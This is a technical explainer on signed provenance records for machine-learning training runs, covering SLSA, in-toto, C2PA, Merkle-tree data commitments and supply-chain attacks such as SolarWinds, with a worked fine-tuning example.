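# Provenance Attestation for Model Training and Build Pipelines

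## What training provenance is and which attackers it addresses

Training provenance attestation is the practice of making signed, checkable records of the data, code, hardware and settings used to produce a particular checkpoint of a machine-learning model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in training. The practice comes from software supply-chain security, where engineers already attach similar records to compiled programs. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), proposed extending the same methods to models.

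Suppose a company receives a checkpoint with a note naming the dataset and code that produced it. Inspecting the weights does little to verify the note, since nobody can read a model's behaviour, let alone its history, from billions of numbers. Retraining from the named data would cost about as much as the original run and still not settle the matter. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights, so a mismatch would not show that the note is false. The best remaining option is evidence gathered during the original run.

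A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 depended on evidence of this kind. The company Upstage had entered its model Solar Open 100B in a government programme that required participants to train their models from scratch. The head of another firm claimed that the model derived from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, citing a 96.8% similarity in certain LayerNorm parameters (a small group of weights that rescale signals inside the network). Upstage replied that these parameters look alike in most language models. It then opened its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 industry and government officials at a livestreamed briefing, which Digital Today covered. The accuser apologised the next day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the logs were false, but Upstage supplied them itself, and an audience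 at a briefing can hardly tell whether a log was written during training or afterwards.

A recipient can check more when a developer publishes everything. In September 2026 MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, launched the K2 Horizon models, promised to release weights, code, training data and methodology, and invited developers to "verify every claim we make along the way". The largest model's card, MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, still listed the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints as forthcoming. Even a recipient who held all of these would need a way to show that the published weights came from the published data and no other data.

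### A training run in outline

Developers begin by preparing data: they collect raw text or images, filter out duplicates and junk, add labels where they need them, and convert the result into numbers. The training code then draws on this data in small groups called batches. For each batch it measures how far the model's outputs fall from the targets and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one such step as

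(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θᵢ stands for the weights before the step, sᵢ for the optimizer's state (typically running averages that the update rule keeps between steps), dᵢ for the batch and f for the update rule. A run applies this rule over and over from a starting point θ₀, s₀. The final weights depend on all of it. A different batch at step 40,000 or a quiet change to f sends every later step somewhere else, so a complete account of a run has to fix the starting point, the rule and the whole ordered sequence of batches.

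The training code periodically saves a checkpoint to disk, often with the optimizer's state, so that a crashed job can resume from it. After the main run, developers usually fine-tune the model on smaller datasets, adjust it using human ratings of its answers, or quantize it, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model takes fewer computing resources to run. Each change produces a new file with its own history.

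Chaudhuri and colleagues treat all this as a kind of build, the software term for a process that turns input artifacts into output artifacts. An artifact is any fixed set of bits that a computer can hash, such as a dataset, a code commit or a model file. In ordinary software the inputs are source code and libraries and the output is a program; in training the inputs are datasets, the training framework, the code that defines the model and often an earlier model. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a record of the process should contain:

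- dataset identifiers, versions and sampling policies
- training scripts, configuration and code commits
- the software environment, down to the container image and library versions
- hyperparameters (the settings of the run), including batch size and random seeds
- the type of accelerator chip and its driver versions
- start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and the digests of the output files

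Developers write much of this down anyway. Tan and colleagues judge that developers rarely bind these records cryptographically to the model they describe.

### The building blocks

Six ideas do most of the work in what follows.

- A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. If one weight changes in a 200-gigabyte checkpoint, the 32-byte digest comes out completely different.
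- A digital signature ties a digest to the holder of a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. For example, a lab signs the digest of its new model, and a downloader recomputes the digest and checks the signature against the lab's public key.
- A Merkle root is one digest that commits to many items. To make it, a program hashes each item, then hashes the digests in pairs, then the pairs of pairs, until a single digest remains. With a dataset of a billion documents, proving that one document belongs takes about 30 digests, less than a kilobyte, and the verifier never sees the other documents.
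- A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which outsiders can detect later changes to an entry. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) gives a use for one: a developer logs the dataset digests before training starts and so cannot quietly revise the list afterwards.
- An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, made by an identified party or device. A testing firm might sign the statement "the model with digest 7c4e… scored 81 on this benchmark".
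- Provenance is a record of what produced an artifact, from which inputs and by what process: "the weights with digest 7c4e… came from running commit a41f… on the dataset with Merkle root 9e02…".

Without a signature, provenance is just text that anyone could have written. SLSA, a specification that grades how trustworthy an artifact's provenance is, accepts unsigned provenance at its lowest level but describes it as trivial to forge. A signature turns provenance into an attestation, but it adds only as much trust as the signer deserves. Even a trustworthy signer can vouch for little about a training run they never observed.

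### Signing a model is not attesting its training

Developers already sign models, but it is easy to read too much into a signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains the main open format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) explains that the signing tool computes a digest for every file in the model's folder, lists the digests, and signs the list. A recipient who checks the signature learns that the expected publisher released these files and that nobody has altered them since. NVIDIA signs the models on its hub this way, and OpenSSF has worked with the model-sharing site Kaggle to generate a signature on upload.

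The same check would succeed on a model that its publisher had trained on the test questions or that an intruder had poisoned halfway through the run. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a checkpoint's hash authenticates the file but gives no information about how it was produced. Sharif notes in a 2026 draft internet standard that Sigstore, the service many publishers use for signing, does not cover the provenance of training data.

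Part of the gap comes from when the model is signed. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish the publisher, whose identity uploads the model, from the trainer, whose identity started the training job. These may be different people, with an internal storage system between them that the trainer has no particular reason to trust. A signature protects the file in that system only if it is made as soon as training ends, rather than at upload. Neither signature covers the training itself. An employee who signs a finished folder of weights can vouch for the folder, but to vouch for the dataset and the code, the signer must have observed the machines reading them. In practice, the signer therefore has to be an automated system that is part of the run.

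Work on end-to-end provenance is still under way. In OpenSSF's July podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), the project's lead, Mihai Maruseac, described it as a goal for coming years. The current format holds one statement per file, so a model with a long history would come with tens of separate attestation files. The group had not yet decided how to combine them.

### SolarWinds, where clean source gave a tampered product

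The standard argument for gathering evidence about the build comes from a 2020 attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their networks. The attackers targeted the server that compiled the source code and did not touch the source code repository, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*.

CrowdStrike's technical analysis, *SUNSPOT*, reports that the malware scanned the server every second for a running copy of the build tool. When Sunspot found one compiling Orion, it checked that a particular source file matched the version the attackers expected, saved a copy, and swapped in a version containing a backdoor. The compiler processed the altered file as usual, and Sunspot restored the original once the build finished. The attackers also wrapped their code in instructions that suppressed compiler warnings, to keep anything odd out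 of the build logs.

SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out through its normal updates (Krebs on Security, 2021). The company estimated in a legal filing that nearly 18,000 customers may have received it (Krebs on Security, 2020). Neither checking the signature, which was valid, nor reading the repository, which was clean, would have revealed the tampering.

A record that named only the source commit would not have caught this. The repository was clean and Sunspot changed the server's copy, so the record would have listed the clean commit as the source of a compromised product. Useful evidence has to cover the bytes the compiler read and come from a component the intruder cannot reach. SLSA's own assessment is only that its higher levels would have made it harder for the attackers to forge provenance and to stay on the build platform.

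An intruder could attack training in the same way, by swapping a batch after the data has passed review or replacing a checkpoint just before a job resumes from it. The damage is also harder to find later, because nobody can read a backdoor in weights line by line, as investigators could after decompiling the Orion component. The surrounding software is exposed too. Early in 2026, attackers got into the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models, and published a version that stole cloud credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus count it as another case in which a legitimate build system validly signed malicious code.

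### Three adversaries

The value of a piece of evidence depends on who might be cheating. In most cases, the adversary is an outsider, an insider or a dishonest producer.

The outsider alters files but has no access to the run or to anyone's signing keys. An outsider might break into a model hub, tamper with a download, or upload a doctored copy under a plausible name. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the attackers edited a popular model to spread misinformation and posted it at a legitimate-looking address. Digests and signatures protect well against these attacks if the recipient knows whose signature to expect. Otherwise, the recipient could accept a doctored model that a stranger has validly signed. Digests and signatures don't protect against an outsider who plants bad text on a web page before the developer collects it, because the developer will hash and sign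 the poisoned page along with everything else.

The insider, which may be an employee or a compromised service with an employee's privileges, alters the run itself. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). It then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that the intern had tampered with code in June and July out of resentment over how resources were allocated (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024). ByteDance says the interference did not affect its official projects. Maruseac mentions cases in which interns corrupted a saved checkpoint so that a colleague's job would restart from bad weights.

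Signing the finished model does not protect against an insider, because the legitimate process signs the model even if the insider has tampered with it. Signing each checkpoint as the job writes it helps, because a job can then reject any checkpoint that fails verification instead of resuming from it. Google's signing library supports this but leaves it off by default, because checkpoints are huge and signing them slows the run. The more general defence is to keep the insider from controlling the record by having a build platform, rather than the person who started the job, generate and sign the provenance, as SLSA's upper levels require.

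The dishonest producer lies about its own training run. It owns the machines, employs the staff and holds the keys. It might want to hide that it trained on benchmark questions or copyrighted books, or that its "from scratch" model began as someone else's. Liu and Sharma formally describe this adversary as a malicious trainer that controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, and may collude with the program that generates the proof. Its only limit is that it cannot break standard cryptography, for instance by finding two inputs with the same digest. It can lie in two basic ways, by using data that it never declared or by claiming to have withheld data that it used.

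Conventional supply-chain tools mainly address outsiders and insiders. According to its documentation, SLSA does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, though it can reduce insider risk within an organisation that the user already trusts. That may well be enough for a company checking its own models, but not for a regulator or a competitor, who suspects the organisation that signs the provenance. An insider who captures the signing system gains much the same power as a malicious organisation. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that whoever controls the attestation infrastructure can issue valid provenance for a poisoned run.

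If a producer may be dishonest, a verifier needs evidence that the producer could not have made up. This evidence might come from a chip whose signing key the producer cannot extract, from recomputing part of the run, or from a mathematical proof about the computation. These approaches still depend on assumptions. For example, the practical version of Liu and Sharma's system relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machine, and the system's guarantees hold only if the trainer cannot reverse-engineer or imitate that program.

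## Writing a provenance statement for a training run

For other people's software to check a training record, the record has to be in a format the software can parse. Two open projects, in-toto and SLSA, together provide one. The in-toto framework, which is for signed statements about the steps of a software supply chain, provides a general container for claims about artifacts. SLSA specifies what to put in the container when the claim is about a build. Both were designed for compiled programs, so parts of a training run don't fit them well.

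*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, advises producers to publish signed claims about their models, because customers can rarely inspect the training data or the pipeline themselves.

### The statement and its envelope

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines three main fields:

- `subject`, the list of artifacts that the claim is about, each with a digest and optionally a name
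- `predicateType`, a URI that identifies the kind of claim
- `predicate`, the claim itself, in whatever structure that kind of claim uses

A model's benchmark score and its training history would go in two statements with the same subject but different predicate types. A tool that supports only one type can skip the other.

Tools match subjects only by digest, so a file's statements still apply after it is renamed. A subject may carry digests from several hash functions, and a match on any one of them is enough. A stronger digest therefore adds no protection if the verifier still accepts an obsolete function, for which an attacker can construct two files with the same digest. The specification leaves the producer and consumer to agree on which functions are acceptable.

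The usual signed wrapper for a statement is DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). *DSSE Envelope* (2024) defines three fields: the payload (the statement encoded in base64), the payload type and a list of signatures. The signer signs a string made of the label "DSSEv1", the length of the type, the type, the length of the payload and the payload. Because the signature covers the type, an attacker cannot pass off a signed message of one type as another. in-toto also defines a bundle, which groups several signed statements.

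### The SLSA provenance fields

For builds, the predicate is SLSA provenance. It consists of a build definition, which covers the inputs, and run details, which cover one particular execution.

- `buildType` identifies a template, with documentation on how to run this sort of job and how to interpret the other fields.
- `externalParameters` holds whatever the platform's user chose. SLSA treats these values as untrusted, so a verifier has to check them.
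- `internalParameters` holds values that the platform set. They are optional, and a verifier who trusts the platform need not check them.
- `resolvedDependencies` lists the artifacts that the job fetched.
- `builder.id` identifies the build platform, meaning all the hardware, software and people that a verifier must trust for the record to be worth anything.
- `metadata` gives a run identifier and the start and finish times.
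- `byproducts` lists other outputs, such as logs, that might help someone debug the job or investigate an incident.

Parameters and dependencies often describe the same thing in different ways. If an engineer asks the platform to use the branch "main", the parameter is the name "main" and the dependency is the commit it pointed to when the job started. Someone can later point a name at something else, but a digest always identifies the same bits.

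SLSA does not prescribe a mapping for training. The table gives one reasonable reading.

| Part of the run | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Code commit | A dependency, with its Git digest; the branch name is an external parameter |
| Container image | A dependency; its digest also fixes the framework and library versions |
| Base model | A dependency, with the digest of its weights |
| Data manifest | A dependency, with a digest or Merkle root for the dataset |
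| Hyperparameters | A configuration file inside the code commit, or external parameters if the engineer types them in |
| Random seed | The same, or an internal parameter if the platform picks the seed |
| Accelerator type and count | An external parameter if the engineer requests them, an internal one if the platform assigns them |
| Logs and intermediate checkpoints | Byproducts |

Keeping the settings in a configuration file follows SLSA's advice. Verifiers need an expected value for every external parameter, and a training job can easily have fifty settings. If the file is committed with the code, verifiers can check all the settings by checking one commit digest.

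### A worked example

Suppose a company called Alder wants a model that answers customer-support questions. It fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter base model on 120,000 support conversations. Training makes two passes over the conversations in batches of 64, which takes 3,750 steps on eight GPUs. The output is one file of about 16 gigabytes. The platform writes the record below, shown here with plain labels instead of URIs and with shortened digests.

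```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "helpdesk-8b.safetensors",
    "digest": {"sha256": "7c4e…"}           // the fine-tuned weights
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "Alder fine-tune v1",
      "externalParameters": {               // what the engineer asked for
        "repository": "support-tuning",
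        "ref": "main",
        "config": "helpdesk.yaml",
        "baseModel": "base-8b",
        "dataset": "support-chats",
        "accelerators": "8 x H100"
      },
      "internalParameters": {               // what the platform chose
        "gpuDriver": "R580"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [             // what those names meant
        {"name": "support-tuning", "digest": {"gitCommit": "a41f…"}},
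        {"name": "training-image", "digest": {"sha256": "51d8…"}},
        {"name": "base-8b",        "digest": {"sha256": "c06b…"}},
        {"name": "support-chats",  "digest": {"merkleRoot": "9e02…"}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "Alder cluster, isolated mode"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-0417",
        "startedOn":  "2026-11-03T09:02:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-11-03T10:41:00Z"
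      },
      "byproducts": [
        {"name": "training-log",    "digest": {"sha256": "2b90…"}},
        {"name": "checkpoint-2000", "digest": {"sha256": "d15a…"}}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Someone who downloads the model can hash the file, find the statement whose subject is 7c4e…, and check the platform's signature on the envelope. They can then trace the file to one commit, one container image, one base model and one dataset.

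The provenance statement does not list the learning rate, batch size or seed, because those are in `helpdesk.yaml` in commit a41f…. Alder can keep the repository private and still show it to an auditor a year later. The auditor recomputes the commit digest to confirm that Alder has not edited the file since the run.

The dataset entry uses a digest type that Alder made up. SLSA's schema permits this, but other people's tools can't compute a `merkleRoot` unless the documentation for the build type explains how. The builder entry includes a mode because SLSA requires separate identifiers for modes of a platform that differ in security. If Alder's cluster also offers interactive notebooks, a notebook job must carry a different identifier and should have a different signer. Otherwise an engineer could use the weaker notebook mode to produce records that appear to come from the stronger mode.

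### Where the mapping strains

`resolvedDependencies` is an unordered collection. The lack of order hardly matters for a compiler, but it does for training. C2PA, a standards coalition for media provenance, warns in its guidance on models that an attacker can poison a model just by changing the order of its data. Alder's record fixes the order only if the training code derives it predictably from the dataset and the seed, and a verifier would have to read the code to find out.

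The list may also be incomplete, because SLSA requires only best effort on dependencies, even at its highest level. A missing entry can matter more for training data than for a compiled program's libraries, since a dispute may be entirely about the dataset that was left out. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe two practical ways to fill in the list. Data-loading libraries can log what they read, but they miss data read by code that bypasses them. Storage systems can log every file access, but it is hard to relate low-level logs to particular models and datasets. A sandbox that blocks undeclared inputs would work better than either but require more resources. Google was exploring the storage logs and had not decided how much detail to keep, with options ranging from a dataset's URI to a cryptographic commitment to every record in it.

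The format assumes one invocation with one start and one finish. Alder's job took 99 minutes, but a long run may crash and restart many times on different machines. A platform could write a separate statement for each uninterrupted stretch, listing the checkpoint from the previous stretch as a dependency. That seems better than one statement for the whole run, which would hide the handovers where someone could swap a checkpoint. SLSA discourages listing every intermediate file as a byproduct but allows files that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce, which seems to include checkpoints.

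Producers can add their own extension fields, such as `alder_gpuHours` for a regulator who wants to estimate compute. SLSA tells consumers to ignore fields they don't recognise, so general-purpose tools would skip it. An extension is a bad place for a warning such as "this run included unlicensed data", because under SLSA's guidelines, deleting an extension should never turn a rejection into an acceptance.

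### Build Levels 0 to 3

SLSA's Build Levels grade how much a provenance record can be trusted, which can vary greatly even between records with identical fields. The current definitions are in version 1.2, which SLSA released on November 24, 2025, and it had announced no later release up to March 2026. Version 1.2 has no profile for machine learning. Work continued on two more tracks, one for dependencies and one for the build environment, which concerns the state of the build machines.

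Level 0 has no requirements. An engineer who fine-tunes a model on a workstation and keeps some notes is at Level 0.

For Level 1, the producer follows a consistent process, the platform automatically generates provenance that identifies the output by digest, and the producer distributes it. Alder could meet these requirements with a few lines at the end of its training script. The record may be incomplete and unsigned, but it is still good for catching honest mistakes, such as releasing a model trained from the wrong branch.

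Level 2 moves the job to hosted infrastructure, and the platform itself must generate and sign the record. SLSA assigns this to the control plane, the component that starts jobs and that their users can't control. Alder's engineers would submit jobs to a shared cluster, whose scheduler would look up the commit and the image and sign the record. But SLSA lets the job report some fields itself, including the digest of the output, which is reasonable because the job's code determines the output anyway. At Level 2 the job may also report its own dependencies, so a platform could sign a dataset digest that it had merely copied from the training script. The documentation behind `builder.id` should disclose this, and anyone relying on a Level 2 record for claims about data should check it.

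Level 3 is about tampering during the run. The signing key must be out of reach of the training code, and one job must not be able to influence another through shared memory, leftover files or a poisoned cache. In practice Alder would have to:

- start every job in a fresh environment
- keep the signing key in a separate service
- stop one job from planting false entries in a cache, such as one for tokenized data, that another job uses
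- record any remote intervention as an external parameter, for instance when an engineer lowers the learning rate halfway through

In May 2026, attackers exploited a build platform that lacked this isolation. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how they combined a poisoned cache with a misconfigured workflow on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated builds. They then took a legitimate identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign malicious packages. The attack began with 84 package artifacts and spread to more than 170 packages, some under the name of the AI company Mistral. Several reports said the packages had valid Level 3 attestations. The signatures were valid, but the platform did not meet Level 3's isolation requirements. Because a level describes the platform, the record alone cannot establish it, and somebody has to assess the platform. In SLSA's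 example for a small software team, the platform's operator certifies itself.

Level 3 also allows a training job to use the network freely, since SLSA leaves hermetic builds, which can read only their declared inputs, to a possible Level 4. It also allows a job to send work to machines outside the platform's trust boundary. A company might well start its training from a hosted build service and run it on its own GPU servers. The record could then meet Level 3 but protect only the part of the job that sent the request, while the weights changed on a machine that the level did not cover. SLSA applies its requirements to every system that informs the provenance, so if the GPU server writes the record or holds credentials for it, the server must meet the level too.

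Level 3 is expensive even for ordinary software. Smith (2025) writes in *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA* that the software company SAS made Level 3 the target for most releases, and that reaching it takes significant investment in the platform. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider the higher levels particularly hard for models, because training is long, resource-intensive and difficult to sandbox.

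### Layouts, or who may do what

A provenance statement covers one job, and a model usually goes through several. At Alder, the data team cleans the conversations, the cluster fine-tunes the model, and a testing firm evaluates it. To check the whole sequence, a verifier needs to know what it should have been. in-toto records this in a signed file called a layout. According to CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment*, the layout specifies which steps must happen, who can carry out each one, and how artifacts pass between them.

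The in-toto specification (2023) defines three roles. The project owner writes and signs the layout. Functionaries, who may be people or automated scripts, perform the steps, and each signs a "link" that lists the step's input and output files with their digests. The client, usually an installer, compares the links with the layout.

Alder's layout would name the data team's key for `prepare-data`, the cluster's key for `fine-tune` and the testing firm's key for `evaluate`. It would also require the dataset going into `fine-tune` to match the one that came out of `prepare-data`. If an insider swaps the dataset between the two steps, the digests differ and the match fails.

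But the failed match does not stop verification by itself. in-toto applies rules in order, much as a firewall does, and each rule removes the files it accounts for from consideration. Any files left at the end are allowed, because every list of rules ends with an implicit "allow everything". Alder has to make "disallow everything" its last rule so that verification rejects the swapped dataset.

A layout can require two or more functionaries to perform a step and report the same result. This works for data preparation if the cleaning script is deterministic, but not for fine-tuning, where two untampered runs will often produce different weights. The layout can also give an expected command for each step, but a mismatch only triggers a warning, since anyone who has stolen a functionary's key can easily fake the command.

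These original layouts work on links. In a guest post for SLSA (2023), an in-toto maintainer described new layouts, then under development, that would apply rules to any kind of in-toto statement, including SLSA provenance, code reviews and runtime traces. A runtime trace can list the files that a process opened, so a verifier could compare a training job's trace with the declared datasets.

in-toto assumes that project owners and functionaries are not malicious and that no two developers collude. It also makes no judgement on the layout itself. A project owner can sign a layout that skips code review and builds on an untrusted server, and verification will pass.

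### SLSA for Models

Google (2023) open-sourced its early work on applying these tools to models. The most direct test, *SLSA for Models*, is a proof of concept that generates SLSA provenance for models on GitHub Actions and Google Cloud. *SLSA for Models on Google Cloud Platform* runs the job with Tekton, an open-source pipeline tool, on Google's managed Kubernetes clusters, and also uses Sigstore.

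The example job trains a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 thumbnail-sized images. It saves the model in one of six TensorFlow or PyTorch formats and generates provenance for the file. A company that serves models could check this provenance before deploying a new one. If someone later found a vulnerability in a training framework, the company could also look up which models it had trained with the affected version.

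The project did not support GPUs, other accelerators, or jobs that take several hours, and left these for future work. It therefore could not handle Alder's fine-tune, let alone the training of its base model. The developers also postponed support for models saved as a folder until SLSA had a standard method. The tool could generate provenance for every file in the folder, but the resulting hashes differed from the single hash that the model-signing tool computed. This gap matters because publishers usually split large models across many files. The proof of concept shows that the format works for a small model in one file, but it provides little evidence about training at scale.

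### C2PA manifests

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains a standard for signed records that accompany photographs and videos. C2PA calls each record a manifest and calls the sources of a work its ingredients. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to models and datasets. A producer cannot embed a manifest in an ordinary dataset file, so the producer stores it in a separate file alongside the dataset.

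Alder's manifest would list `base-8b` and `support-chats` as the two ingredients of `helpdesk-8b`, each with a location and a hash. For a longer run, the guidance suggests a manifest for each intermediate checkpoint, with the previous checkpoint and the training dataset as ingredients. This suits restarts better than SLSA's single start and finish. C2PA can also record a model's use, since the manifest of a generated image can list the model as an ingredient.

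C2PA's guidance is weaker on the training process because it leaves hyperparameters, training tools and the security of the training environment for later. As a result, there is no agreed place for much of what Alder's SLSA record contains. A producer may attach an attestation about the devices that created the model, but the guidance does not require the training platform to write the manifest, so an employee could write it instead. C2PA seems better suited to tracing what a model descends from, and SLSA to showing how a particular job ran.

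The model-signing format may eventually include some of the same information. OpenSSF (2025) said its working group was talking to the Coalition for Secure AI about adding training data sources and hardware to the signature file.

### What SLSA leaves out

SLSA's listed exclusions include code quality and the trustworthiness of dependencies. A model trained with a careless script can therefore still have a Level 3 record. Alder's fine-tune could also reach Level 3 on top of a base model with no provenance, and a backdoor in `base-8b` would carry over into the fine-tuned model despite its Level 3 record.

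The third exclusion is the malicious producer. Alder runs its own cluster. SLSA counts the administrators as part of the platform and acknowledges that they could tamper with jobs or the control plane. If Alder's management wanted a false record, its own staff could sign one, and every check described above would pass.

If Alder rented an outside cloud provider's platform, it would no longer control the signing key, but it would still write the training code. The script in commit a41f… could load the support conversations, ignore them, and download finished weights from somewhere else. The provider would then sign an accurate account of the commit, the declared inputs and the output, even though the model never trained on the conversations. If the repository were public, somebody might read the script and notice. For closed-source software, SLSA offers no solution to malicious producers,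 according to its own table of threats.

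## Committing to the training data before training starts

Alder's provenance statement identifies its training data by a Merkle root, 9e02…. The platform signs whatever root the job reports, so Alder could train on one set of conversations, then assemble a cleaner set and report that set's root. A producer can rule this out by committing to its data, that is, by publishing a digest of it before training. Afterwards, it cannot substitute different data under the same digest.

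The commitment covers a data manifest, a file that lists what is in the dataset and describes how the producer prepared it.

### From snapshot to logged root

1. Fix a snapshot. The producer copies the data to storage that nobody can edit, and keeps the copy, because an auditor can't check a digest against data that no longer exists.
2. Hash each record. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, compute each leaf of the tree as lᵢ = H(xᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ metaᵢ). Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ the desired answer, and metaᵢ the record's source, licence and a digest of the preprocessing code. The producer then can't quietly change a record's licence after the fact.
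3. Build a Merkle tree over the leaves to get the root.
4. Write the root, the number of records and the preparation rules into the manifest, and sign it.
5. Put the manifest's digest in a transparency log before the first training step. Users of Rekor, the log that Sigstore runs, can check a cryptographic proof that it contains an entry, as Blauzvern and Martin-Jones (2025), in *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset*, explain.

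Two details are easy to get wrong in step 2. The symbol ‖ means that the program joins the pieces end to end, so it also needs to hash their lengths. Otherwise someone could move the last word of the prompt to the start of the answer without changing the digest. Short records also need a salt, a random string that the producer hashes along with the record and keeps secret. Every membership proof reveals the leaf digest of a neighbouring record, so without a salt, a recipient could recover a short record such as "please reset my password" by hashing guesses.

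### Why the date matters

Suppose a publisher accuses Alder of training on its help articles, and Alder has not yet published a manifest. Alder can delete the articles from its list, rebuild the tree and sign the result. The model's weights would be little help in exposing the deletion. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given record, can neither reliably confirm nor refute that it did. If Alder logged the tree's root before the training run, the edited list will not match that root, so Alder has to defend the original list.

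Honest producers benefit too, because a team that reconstructs its data pipeline months later will forget details. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording the history of models, captures each transformation close to where it happens, to get more accurate metadata than a record added afterwards.

A signature alone is weak evidence of a date, because the signer's computer supplies the time. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft note that the signer may have set the clock to a false time. They suggest instead using a trusted timestamping service or a shared ledger that preserves the order of publication.

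Even a reliable date shows only that the manifest existed by then. Alder could train on any data in October, log a clean manifest on November 2, and claim that the run started on November 3. One remedy is to make the run depend on something nobody could have known in October. For example, Alder could agree to use as its random seed the first number published after the log entry by a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. The seed determines the order of the batches, so weights from an October run would not match the declared order. An auditor would still have to recompute some of the training to detect the mismatch.

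### An address, a digest or a leaf per record

| What the manifest contains | Cost to the producer | What it can later prove |
|---|---|---|
| A web address for the dataset | Almost nothing | That the producer named this address, but not what was there at the time |
| One digest for the whole dataset | One pass over the data, and 32 bytes of storage | That a complete copy is unchanged |
| One leaf per record | The same pass, plus storage for the tree | That a particular record is in the dataset, without revealing the text of the others |

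A web address is the weakest option because, like the branch name in Alder's record, it can later point to something else. Two people who download the images from the same list of a million links a year apart will probably get different datasets, even if nobody is cheating.

The third option needs only a short proof for each document, even when the dataset is large. With 2³⁰ documents (about 1.07 billion), the tree has 30 levels between a leaf and the root, because pairing the digests halves their number at each level. To prove that a document belongs, the producer supplies the document, its position, and one neighbouring digest for each level. With SHA-256, these digests take 30 × 32 = 960 bytes, and doubling the dataset adds one more digest. The verifier hashes the document, combines the result with the first digest, hashes again, and continues up the tree. If the final result equals the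 published root, the document was in the dataset.

If the documents average 5 kilobytes, the dataset is about 5.4 terabytes. A processor core that hashes a gigabyte per second would finish in an hour and a half, and the work splits easily across cores. Storing the whole tree takes about 64 gibibytes, a little over 1% of the size of the data. This computation and storage are trivial compared with what it takes to train a model on a billion documents.

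Many producers will find it easier to hash the files in which they already store the data. C2PA suggests this for collections, with a list of file locations and hashes. The model-signing library can hash files whole or in shards, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, proposed extending the library to datasets. For the billion documents in 10,000 files, a list of digests takes 320 kilobytes. But to prove that one document is in the dataset, the producer has to hand over the whole file containing it, which holds about 107,000 documents. That is fine for a public dataset but not for Alder, whose files contain other customers' conversations.

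Hashing in larger pieces also caused trouble in VAMP, which Stokes and colleagues adapted from a Microsoft system for authenticating news photos and videos. A dataset's creator signs a manifest containing hashes of the data and labels, and the trainer checks the data against it, either once before training or continuously as the data streams in. A hash for each batch is convenient for continuous checking, but developers usually settle on a batch size by experiment, so the creator would have to compute a set of hashes for every size that someone might try. Some training methods even change the size during the run. Using one leaf per record avoids this problem, because the trainer can check any batch by checking its members. For a batch of 64 from the billion documents, the paths take at most about 61 kilobytes.

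VAMP mainly protects data on its way from an honest creator to an honest trainer. Stokes and colleagues write that if the hashes match, "the system's integrity is assured". That claim is too strong if the creator or trainer may be lying, since the hashes show only that the data matches what somebody signed.

### Between the manifest and the model

Developers rarely train a model on the snapshot itself. They filter and label the data first, and Chaudhuri and colleagues note that developers may also fill in missing fields from other datasets or generate extra examples with another model. Each step produces a different dataset, so the history has to include it.

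Suppose Alder exported 150,000 conversations and filtered them to the 120,000 it used. It can commit to both sets and sign a statement that links the two roots and identifies the filtering code. An auditor with access to the export can then rerun the filter and check whether the output matches the second root. VAMP has a similar feature, a "transformation manifest" that points back to the manifests of the sources.

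This works for simple rules, such as deleting exact duplicates. It works less well if a neural network scores each conversation for quality, because the scores may vary slightly between machines. If even one conversation near the cutoff is kept on one machine and dropped on another, the root changes. In that case Alder should also commit to the list of conversations it kept. An auditor also can't recompute human labels, so Alder has to commit to the labels themselves.

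The producer needs a digest of the code and vocabulary of the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model takes as input. Training code also often joins documents end to end and cuts the result into pieces of equal length, so one training example may contain the end of one document and the start of another. If the tree's leaves are documents, the producer also needs either an index that maps them to these pieces or a second tree over the pieces.

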